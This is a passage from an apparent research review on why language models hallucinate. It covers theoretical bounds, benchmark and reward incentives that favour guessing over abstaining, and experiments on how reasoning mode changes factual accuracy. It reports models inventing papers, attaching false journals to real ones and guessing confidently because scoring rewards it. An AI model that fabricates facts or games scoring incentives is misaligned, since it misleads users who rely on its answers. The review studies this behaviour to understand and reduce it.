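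Experiments support the theory's general picture better than its exact predictions. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the weight of each term, when fitted to real results, varied considerably with model type, model size and the data. Kalai and Vempala concede that rates might be lower than their bound for real text, where each document contains many facts.

### Facts that do not fit in memory

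The bound gives little reason to expect invented citations. Published articles tend to appear many times in training data, in reference lists, indexes and their authors' CVs, so the share of articles that appear only once should be small. Kalai and Vempala therefore suspect another cause, such as a model's limited capacity to store facts. They also see no statistical reason for errors about a supplied document, since a system could check each claim against the text and remove any that fail.

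*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) analyzes how limited memory would lead a model to accept falsehoods even if it had seen every fact and its data were perfect. The model must store the facts and tell them apart from an enormous number of random falsehoods. The paper proves that if the model accepts every fact and also wrongly accepts a share ε of the falsehoods, it needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. An ε of 1% takes 6.6 bits, and 0.1% takes 10. Each halving of ε takes one more bit per fact, and in the paper's limiting case, where facts are vanishingly rare, no finite number of bits brings ε to zero.

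Guo and Li show that a model short of memory achieves a lower loss, under a standard training loss, by giving every fact high confidence and some falsehoods the same high confidence than by forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of all of them. They saw this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs). This limits abstention, because no confidence threshold can separate a fact from a falsehood with the same score. A stricter threshold can remove more false claims only by rejecting more true ones. Guo and Li also suggest that language and reasoning skills usually take up memory that random facts would need, because those skills do more to reduce the training loss. Giving the model a database or documents to consult relieves the memory shortage.

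### Judging an answer and producing one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the earlier result to cover prompts, abstentions and errors of other kinds. They do it by connecting the task of writing a valid answer with the apparently easier task of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the examples are valid text from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a text "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. The result, for a model without prompts, is

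err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the model's error rate on the "Is it valid?" test, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single point, as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training source.

The inequality follows from bounding the two parts of the test error. Twice the test error equals the share of valid text at or below the threshold plus the share of possible errors above it. The model generates each error above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so their combined probability is at least their share of all errors. If the model gives too little probability to valid text, the missing probability must go to errors below the threshold, apart from the two small corrections.

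When the model answers prompts, the ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If a model with δ = 0 misjudges 10% of the test, it answers wrongly at least 0.2 − 2/364 of the time, or just over 19%.

Ordinary training tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally make that change. But a system need not stay calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe one that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for calculations, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

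### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination survives the later training meant to remove it because of how developers grade models. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. A model therefore scores best on average by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

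They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
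|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of t = 2/3.

AA-Omniscience's net score works like the row for 0.5. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, models A (40 right, 30 wrong) and B (55 right, 36 wrong) from the earlier example would score −50 and −53. Both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, so neither is fit for a use where mistakes are that serious unless it becomes more selective. Stating the threshold in the question lets a model be more selective, and lets an evaluator check whether it answers less often as the threshold rises.

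The argument about grading proves that guessing is the best strategy for a model that maximises its test score, but it does not measure how much of the hallucination in current products comes from this incentive. The direct benefit of changing the grading rule would be better decisions about when to abstain, rather than more correct answers. Experiments are needed to show whether training with rewards based on the changed rule works in practice.

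### Why some errors are inevitable, and how rare they can be

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using the theory of what computers can compute. They define hallucination as any failure to reproduce the output of a "ground truth" function, which assigns one correct answer to every possible input. They use a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. They list all the models in some class and all possible questions, then choose the truth so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on.

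| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth, by construction | no | no | yes |

In a variation of this argument, every model makes infinitely many errors. If answers can be any text, the correct answer to each question can be chosen to differ from the answers of every model listed so far. The third model, for example, is then wrong on the third question and all later ones. The argument also applies to any single model, including one that writes a reasoning trace. Xu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, cannot eliminate hallucination.

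The theorem shows that for any model, there is some possible truth on which it fails. The proof constructs that truth from the model's own answers and does not connect it to law, medicine or any other subject people ask about. It also does not show how often models fail. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nonetheless concludes from a similar argument that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

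*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) rejects that conclusion because an infinite set of questions can still be very unlikely to come up. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first twenty questions and wrong on all the rest is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it gives a wrong answer only about once in a million uses.

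Suzuki and colleagues also prove that with enough correct training data, drawn from the same distribution as users' questions, the probability of hallucination can fall below any chosen level. Their proof relies on a program that memorises the answers to all short questions. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and they do not suggest building it. The proof shows that infinitely many errors need not mean frequent errors, but it gives no reason to expect a low rate in practice, because a training set of realistic size will miss rare facts.

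Another reply is that a model can abstain. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem for individual models does not apply once a model can draw on outside knowledge. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers formal theories of arithmetic rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. For such a theory, no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes, even if it may abstain on all the others. A program that always finishes and avoids errors must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often deployed models hallucinate.

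### What this predicts for reasoning

Reasoning should help most with facts that a model can work out. Kalai and Vempala's bound assumes that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true, and that assumption fails when a model can derive some of them. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace, spelled the word out and correctly found one. The trace helps because models read the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP", not as separate letters. V3 and R1 also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the trace.

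Some answers follow from known premises but take too long to derive. The content of a well-encrypted message is an example, and the right response to a request to decrypt one may be "I don't know".

A model cannot deduce an arbitrary fact that it never learned. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. It could not have deduced the right one by reasoning for longer. If the date is stored in the model's parameters, though, writing out related facts might help retrieve it, and Yu and colleagues cite evidence that extra deliberation can improve recall without any change to the model. Reasoning might also help a model identify a birthday as something that has to be learned rather than deduced, and so abstain.

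When a model may not abstain, reasoning can make its answers fit the request better without consistently making them more accurate. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Niimi chose topics on which most of the important papers appeared at conferences, and required the models to fill in every field of each record. With little or no reasoning, the models often broke the journal-only rule by listing real conference papers or preprints, which made up 75% of GPT-5.2's entries and 66% of Gemini's. With more reasoning, those shares fell to 13% and 26%, but the models more often invented papers or presented real conference papers as journal articles. On a scale from 0 for an invented paper to 2 for an accurate record, GPT-5.2's average rose slightly, from 1.48 to 1.56, while Gemini's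 fell from 1.57 to 1.37.

Professional questions usually mix the two kinds of fact. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a client's claim was filed too late. A model can derive from the dates in the file that two years and three months passed between the injury and the filing. The time limit is arbitrary, since the legislature could have chosen two years or three. If the limit is two years and the model recalls it as three, it will wrongly advise that the claim was filed in time, even though its arithmetic is correct.

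## The same model with and without thinking

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which gave different counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", differ both in their training and in whether they write a reasoning trace. Many newer models allow a cleaner comparison because users can turn thinking on and off. The parameters are the same in both settings, so the model has the same stored facts, and any difference in its answers comes from what happens after it receives the question.

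The effect of thinking depends on the task. It usually helps a model recall facts and read a text it has been given. Its effect on predicting what will happen next varies from test to test, and when a request has no true answer, thinking can make the errors harder to spot. Most of the experiments used models from 2025 and early 2026, so they are a better guide to how thinking works than to the error rates of current products.

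### What the switch leaves uncontrolled

Switching off a model's thinking removes the reasoning trace, but it can also change the prompt and the sampling settings. In Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, it inserts an empty reasoning block after the question, so the model goes straight to its answer (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*). Qwen3's developers also recommend different sampling settings for the two modes. Wang and colleagues followed that advice and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without. Part of any difference in results between the modes could therefore come from the sampling settings.

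Thinking cannot be turned off in some models. In a study of cognitive bias in models, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and a thinking version of Qwen3 kept writing traces even with a thinking budget of zero. The study had to use sibling models as the baseline, so its comparison does not separate the effect of thinking from differences in training.

The most important uncontrolled difference is often how willing the model is to answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, ran several models with and without thinking on 800 questions from SimpleQA, the test of short factual answers. The table gives percentages of all questions, except in the last column.

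| Model | Thinking | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | On | 41.4 | 14.9 | 43.7 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4 | 48.1 | 29.5 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8 | 77.1 | 19.1 | 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3 | 30.0 | 66.7 | 90 |

With thinking, GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones while abstaining less, which is an improvement however heavily one penalises mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more right and more wrong answers, and its attempts were barely more reliable than without thinking, so the main change was that it answered more questions. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell by 61%, but nearly all of that improvement came from abstaining more often, and its right answers also fell slightly.

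These three models had the same prompt in both modes, with an instruction to answer only if sure. Claude Sonnet 4 had a different prompt with thinking on, which included an instruction to use its whole thinking budget. Its results with thinking on (2.9 points more right answers and 8.8 points more wrong ones) therefore combine the effects of thinking and of that instruction.

Zhao and colleagues also used FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. With thinking, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, while its wrong answers rose only from 10.4% to 15.4%. A trace is clearly useful for such questions because the model can write down the year before it looks for the album. The reason a trace would help with SimpleQA is less clear, since most of its questions ask for a single fact.

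### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

A model may get a question wrong because it never stored the fact or because it can't retrieve a fact it stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question, with thinking off. To test whether it could recall the fact, they removed the passage and asked four questions (for the Oasis fact, two about the club and two about the band). A model passed the recall test only if it answered each of the four correctly in more than half of its graded tries.

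GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly 26% to 34% of them. Thinking reduced these failures to 11% or 12%. Among models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that the model had not stored. Thinking helped most with rare facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most-visited fifth.

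Missing knowledge is therefore a less common cause of error than it seems, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Developers make sure their models train on Wikipedia, but a minor court decision may appear in the training data once or never, so the 95% figure should not be applied to legal research. The test also leaves abstentions out of its scores, so it measures whether thinking helps a model find a fact, but not whether the model abstains when it can't find one.

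### How a trace helps recall

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking has this effect. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 questions from SimpleQAVerified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions ask, for example, who wrote a book or which company makes a product. For each question they drew 100 answers with thinking and 100 without, then compared pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is right.

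Comparing pass@k with and without thinking at large values of k shows whether thinking finds new answers or only makes the model repeat answers it already gives more often. If thinking only raised the chance of a right answer from 0.3 to 0.5 per try, the model would find the answer within ten tries 97% of the time without thinking and 99.9% of the time with it, so the gap would almost close. Gekhman and colleagues found that pass@k stayed higher with thinking even at 100 tries, and that the gap often grew. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQAVerified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k. Thinking therefore brings out some answers that the model almost never gives without it. However, pass@k ignores the wrong answers that come with the right one, so a high score doesn't help a lawyer who gets 100 different case names and can't tell which one is correct.

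The gain does not seem to come mainly from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQAVerified are labeled as needing a single step, and thinking did not help reliably more with the complex ones, although there were few of them. Gekhman and colleagues then tested two other explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first possible explanation was that the extra tokens help regardless of their content. A model runs through its layers once for every token, so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the real trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single try rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQAVerified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

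In one example, the model had to give the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking, but gave the correct year, 2018, with either the real trace or the long filler. In the real trace, the model had only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not carry out.

The model might perform better in thinking mode because its training favoured that mode. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues tried writing "Let me think." just once. The long filler consistently did better than the single sentence, so the amount of computation matters too. But on SimpleQAVerified, the benefit grew only until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, then declined.

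Filler never matched the real traces over the full range of k, but it came close on a single try. The real traces were 27.9% accurate in a later test on 975 of the 1,000 SimpleQAVerified questions, compared with 26.2% for filler on all 1,000. Most of what an ordinary user gains from thinking on this test may therefore come from computation that the trace does not describe. If so, reading the trace would not show why the answer improved.

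The other explanation was that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to find. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model to extract the facts from each trace. They removed any that repeated the question or revealed either the correct answer or the one the model had chosen. They then turned thinking off and supplied the remaining facts with the question. As a control, they supplied a meaningless sentence repeated to a similar length.

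The facts worked much better than the control and recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. Asked who the tenth king of Nepal was, the model without thinking named a king from a different dynasty. Its thinking trace had listed the kings in order. Given that list without the statement that identified the tenth king, the model correctly named Birendra. Given the meaningless control text instead, it named the seventh king. When Gekhman and colleagues removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but did not disappear.

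### False facts in the trace

A model that recalls facts to help it answer a question can also recall false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts extracted from all 100 traces for each question. They called a trace clean if every fact in it was correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. On SimpleQAVerified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

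Difficult questions could explain this gap, since they are likely to lead to both false facts and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten hallucinated traces and ten clean ones, plotted the share of right answers after the hallucinated traces against the share after the clean ones, and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be 1. It was 0.84 for SimpleQAVerified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

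This check is still observational, because the false facts came from the model itself and were not assigned at random. If the model confuses two people with the same surname early in a trace, for example, the confusion could cause both a false date of birth and a wrong final answer. Correcting the date would then leave the answer wrong. A stronger test would insert a false fact into a clean trace, or correct one in a hallucinated trace, and check whether the answer changes. The slope is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a share based on ten traces is noisy, and noise in the horizontal variable tends to flatten a fitted line even when there is no real difference.

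The audit might still help choose between traces. Gekhman and colleagues estimated that keeping only traces whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy on SimpleQAVerified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But the filter needs a checker with web search, and a system with web search could usually look up the answer directly, so the result is more useful for guiding training than for filtering traces in a product.

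### Right answers that thinking spoils

Thinking can raise a model's average score while making its answers to some questions worse. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3 models of five sizes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with and without thinking, and compared the answers. An answer counts as repaired if thinking changed it from wrong to right, and as spoiled if thinking changed it from right to wrong. Figures are percentages of all questions, and sizes are in billions of parameters.

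| Size | Wrong in both modes | Repaired | Spoiled | Right in both modes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 62.98 | 12.32 | 5.38 | 19.32 | 6.94 |
| 4 | 48.06 | 12.15 | 5.83 | 33.96 | 6.32 |
| 8 | 36.08 | 11.74 | 7.50 | 44.68 | 4.24 |
| 14 | 30.43 | 10.45 | 6.75 | 52.36 | 3.70 |
| 32 | 28.60 | 10.22 | 6.27 | 54.92 | 3.95 |

With thinking on, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.24 points overall, but it got about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without thinking wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. When thinking turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the trace often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

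Some of the changes in the table are due to chance rather than thinking. Both modes sample at random, so asking the same questions twice in one mode would also repair some answers and spoil others. These chance changes should roughly cancel out, which makes the net gain more reliable than the separate figures for repaired and spoilt answers. A second run in each mode would show how many changes happen by chance.

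Ideally, a system would think only when thinking helps. Choosing the better mode for every question would have given the 8-billion-parameter model 63.9% accuracy on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to choose, but its accuracy was 54.9%, lower than the 56.4% from thinking every time. They had more success with MARGO, which trains the model itself.

### Thinking for longer

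Many products let the user or developer choose how long a model thinks. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models at increasing levels of effort on SimpleQA, FRAMES and FACTS Parametric, which tests recall with questions like those people type into a search engine. Turning thinking on raised accuracy for most of the models they tested both with and without it, but further thinking added little. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three tests.

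Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and 12 for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

To find out why, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at one level of effort but not at another. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new wrong answers with more thinking were to questions on which it had abstained at low effort. Grok-3 mini improved mostly by abstaining more. Of the wrong answers that disappeared with more thinking, 93% became abstentions and 7% became correct. In both models, longer thinking mostly changed how often the model answered, and added few correct answers.

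Sometimes a model abstains only because its thinking budget runs out. With 256 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out while still planning how to answer a question about the size of a bail bond, and it abstained. With 512 tokens, it finished its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer. A developer who saw only the two error rates might conclude that the smaller budget had made the model more careful.

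Zhao and colleagues compare another pattern in the traces to confirmation bias. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b guesses that a computer scientist received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invents supporting details and becomes "fairly sure" of the year, which is wrong. The researchers also report that the final wrong answer first appears 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens at high effort than at low effort. The wording of a trace is also weak evidence of what caused the answer, as the experiment with filler showed.

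A mathematical argument explains why more thinking cannot keep adding right answers. Thinking only processes what the trained model already contains. If I(A; X) is the number of bits of information that X gives about the right answer A, then

I(A; final answer) ≤ I(A; trace) ≤ I(A; trained model)

For a question with m equally likely answers, a result called Fano's inequality turns this limit into a minimum error rate:

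error rate ≥ 1 − (I(A; trained model) + 1) / log₂ m

For a stranger's birthday, m = 365 and log₂ m ≈ 8.5. If the model has no information about the date, it must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. If it has 3 bits, enough to narrow the date to about 46 days, the minimum is 53%. Abstentions count as failures here, so the bound limits how often the model can be right, but does not determine how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

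The bound is compatible with the gains in recall because it applies to the information in the parameters, not to what the model can produce without thinking. A short trace may be enough to retrieve most of that information. Longer thinking becomes useful again if the model can obtain new information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions about obscure, interlinked facts. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

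Instead of generating one long reasoning trace, a model can sample several answers and take a majority vote. Using 15 samples instead of one reduced GPT-5 mini's wrong answers by 8 points. On SimpleQA, 74% of the wrong answers removed by voting became abstentions and 26% became correct. Voting exposes confabulations because unstable answers rarely win a majority, but it seldom produces the correct answer.

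### Reading and prediction

A lawyer or clinician often gives the model the relevant facts, and the model has to read them correctly and work out what follows. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) test this with small artificial worlds whose complete state a program tracks. They count any claim that is false in the reference world as a hallucination, following the definition in their earlier paper. This includes failed predictions, which many people would call mistakes.

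One part of the test uses gridworlds, which are simple maps with rooms, doors and objects that the model receives as text. Perceptual questions are about what is on the map now, while causal questions are about what will happen next, such as which tiles will be passable once a room floods. Another part uses chess positions and includes questions about long sequences of moves with no board shown. The table shows the percentage error rates of two Claude models.

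| Task | Opus 4.6, off | Opus 4.6, on | Sonnet 4.6, off | Sonnet 4.6, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, reading the map | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Gridworld, predicting events | 20.1 | 25.2 | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| Chess, reading the board | 28.0 | 22.7 | 33.3 | 10.7 |
| Chess, looking ahead | 50.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| Chess, tracking a long game | 29.2 | 2.1 | 31.3 | 8.3 |

Thinking helped both models with reading and with keeping track of a long game. The answers to these tasks are in the text, and a model can use its trace to go through the text item by item and note what it finds. In the gridworlds, however, thinking made both models worse at prediction, which raised their overall error rates by half a point. Liu and colleagues suggest that prediction gives a model more chances to make up plausible intermediate states, which it then treats as real in later steps.

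The chess results show that thinking does not always harm prediction. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made errors on 43% of the questions about looking ahead with thinking off, and on 1% with it on. Chess has fixed rules that appear throughout the training data, while the gridworlds have unfamiliar rules and notice boards that are sometimes misleading. Even accurate notices can increase errors. On one gridworld level, Opus 4.6 made errors on 42.0% of questions with an accurate notice and 28.4% without it. A trace adds more text for the model to rely on, which may partly explain why thinking hurts in the gridworlds, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

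The most realistic part of HalluWorld uses long records of commands and output from software engineering work. Sonnet 4.6 answered 79.2% of the questions correctly without thinking and 86.2% at the highest level of effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 86.4% to 94.9%. But on questions that the record did not settle, GPT-5.5 did worse at three of its four thinking levels than with no thinking. A doctor using a model would need it to recognise this kind of gap if a patient's file did not mention an allergy.

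The token limits in these tests also favored thinking. By default, the models had 256 tokens for the answer, plus about 16,000 for thinking if it was on. A model with thinking off therefore had little room to work anything out in its answer, and it might do better than the "off" columns suggest if it could answer at ordinary length.

Thinking also helps models check text for errors, but not in every respect. With thinking on, Qwen3 models in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) were better at finding and correcting hallucinated passages. On a second set of texts, they found more of the hallucinations but labeled passages "uncertain" less often. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether models trust a source less if its statistics are impossible. Three Claude models and Qwen3-32B treated such sources almost exactly like sources with valid statistics, whether thinking was on or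 off.

### Requests with no true answer

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests how models answer questions about things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen made more than 62,000 names by recombining parts of real ones. The made-up names include the legal term "reversion nullius" and an event called the "Delta Air train crash". They kept a name only if it appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Another model judged whether each reply abstained, and Jung and Gonen counted any reply that did not abstain as a hallucination.

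The comparison of thinking levels covers one model, gpt-oss-20b, at low and medium effort. The rates are percentages of the replies the model finished.

| Question | Invented terms, low | Invented terms, medium | Invented names of events, works and places, low | Invented names of events, works and places, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| What does it mean? | 54.8 | 41.0 | 61.5 | 57.7 |
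| When did it start or happen? | 55.0 | 30.5 | 56.2 | 38.0 |
| Where did it start or happen? | 72.7 | 43.9 | 80.4 | 67.5 |

The model made things up less often with more thinking on every type of question, but the wording of the question had a far larger effect. At medium effort, the model rarely said a fictitious event was real when asked directly, but it gave a location in two-thirds of its replies when the wording implied that the event was real. A lawyer is therefore safer asking whether a case exists before asking what the court decided.

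The improvement contrasts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the same model gave many more wrong answers on SimpleQA at high effort. SimpleQA's questions are about real things, so a longer trace can turn up related facts that encourage a guess, while an invented name may give the model nothing to build on. Fan and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why models abstained on invented papers but guessed about obscure ones. Zhao and colleagues' experiment also used different prompts and levels of effort from this one. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b often exceeded its token limit before answering, and leaving out the unfinished replies may have removed some questions it would have got wrong.

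Models also sometimes hallucinate when they abstain, which the scores don't show. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions from various models and found that 11 contained a false or invented claim about something related. In one, the model said that no Delta Air train crash was widely known, then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

Niimi's test required journal articles on topics where most papers are conference papers. It shows what can happen when a request is hard to satisfy and the model is not allowed to abstain. The table sorts the 250 records from each run. The first row shows the records left after subtracting the three types of error Niimi reports, and may include articles with small mistakes in their details.

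| Record | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real journal article, as requested | 31 | 163 | 53 | 123 |
| Real paper, but not from a journal | 187 | 33 | 165 | 65 |
| Real paper with a false journal | 12 | 27 | 17 | 32 |
| Invented paper | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |

Niimi emphasises the errors. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 broke the journal-only rule far less often, but it attached false journals to more than twice as many papers. It also invented slightly more papers, though that increase could be due to chance. Gemini invented twice as many with reasoning as without. However, GPT-5.2 supplied about five times as many articles of the type the user wanted, so reasoning made it much better at the task. But its remaining errors are more dangerous, because a false journal, volume and page number are hard to notice when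 the paper's title and authors are real, whereas a conference paper with correct details is easy to recognise as the wrong type of source.

In one case, GPT-5.2 or Gemini cited "Autoformer", a well-known NeurIPS paper, as an article in an IEEE journal, with made-up volume and page numbers. Niimi points out that a legal research tool could similarly present a real lower-court ruling as a Supreme Court decision because the user had asked for binding precedent. Someone who checked only that the case existed would miss the error. Niimi recommends that designers let the model say it does not know, or give it another fallback response, when it cannot meet the conditions. The experiment did not test that option, so its results don't show how many of the false journals and invented papers would have become abstentions.

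## Training models to reason, and training them to be factual

Training a model to reason changes its parameters, which turning thinking on does not do, so it can affect which facts the model recalls and how often it answers instead of responding "I don't know." Researchers have disagreed about the effect on hallucination since April 2025, when OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model, o3, hallucinated twice as often as the older o1 on a test of questions about people. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing models that differ in many ways besides reasoning. When this training increases hallucination, one likely cause is the reward it uses, which developers can change.

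### How the reward treats a guess

Developers train models to reason by imitation, by trial and error, or both. In imitation, known as supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Most of the problems come from mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. The program normally ignores the steps, so training does not penalize a false statement in the reasoning trace if the final answer is right.

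A popular algorithm called GRPO scores each response against the other responses to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times: it guesses correctly once, answers wrongly five times and says "I don't know" twice. The table shows each response's reward minus the group mean, before the division, under the usual reward and under one that penalises errors.

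| Response | Right 1, anything else 0 | Right 1, "I don't know" 0, wrong −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.875 | +1.5 |
| "I don't know" | −0.125 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | −0.125 | −0.5 |

The usual reward discourages abstentions as much as wrong answers, and it reinforces guesses that happen to be right. If none of the eight responses to a question is right, they all receive zero reward and the model learns nothing from them, even though abstaining would have been the best response. Kalai and colleagues' argument that benchmarks favour guessing therefore applies to training too.

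Reinforcement learning may also make errors harder to catch. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which a model without this training catches up with a trained one when both get many tries. This suggests that training mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, although other studies in the survey found that trained models reached new solutions. If training also narrows the range of answers to factual questions, a trained model will repeat a wrong answer more consistently, and a user who asks again will catch fewer errors.

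### Questions with no answer

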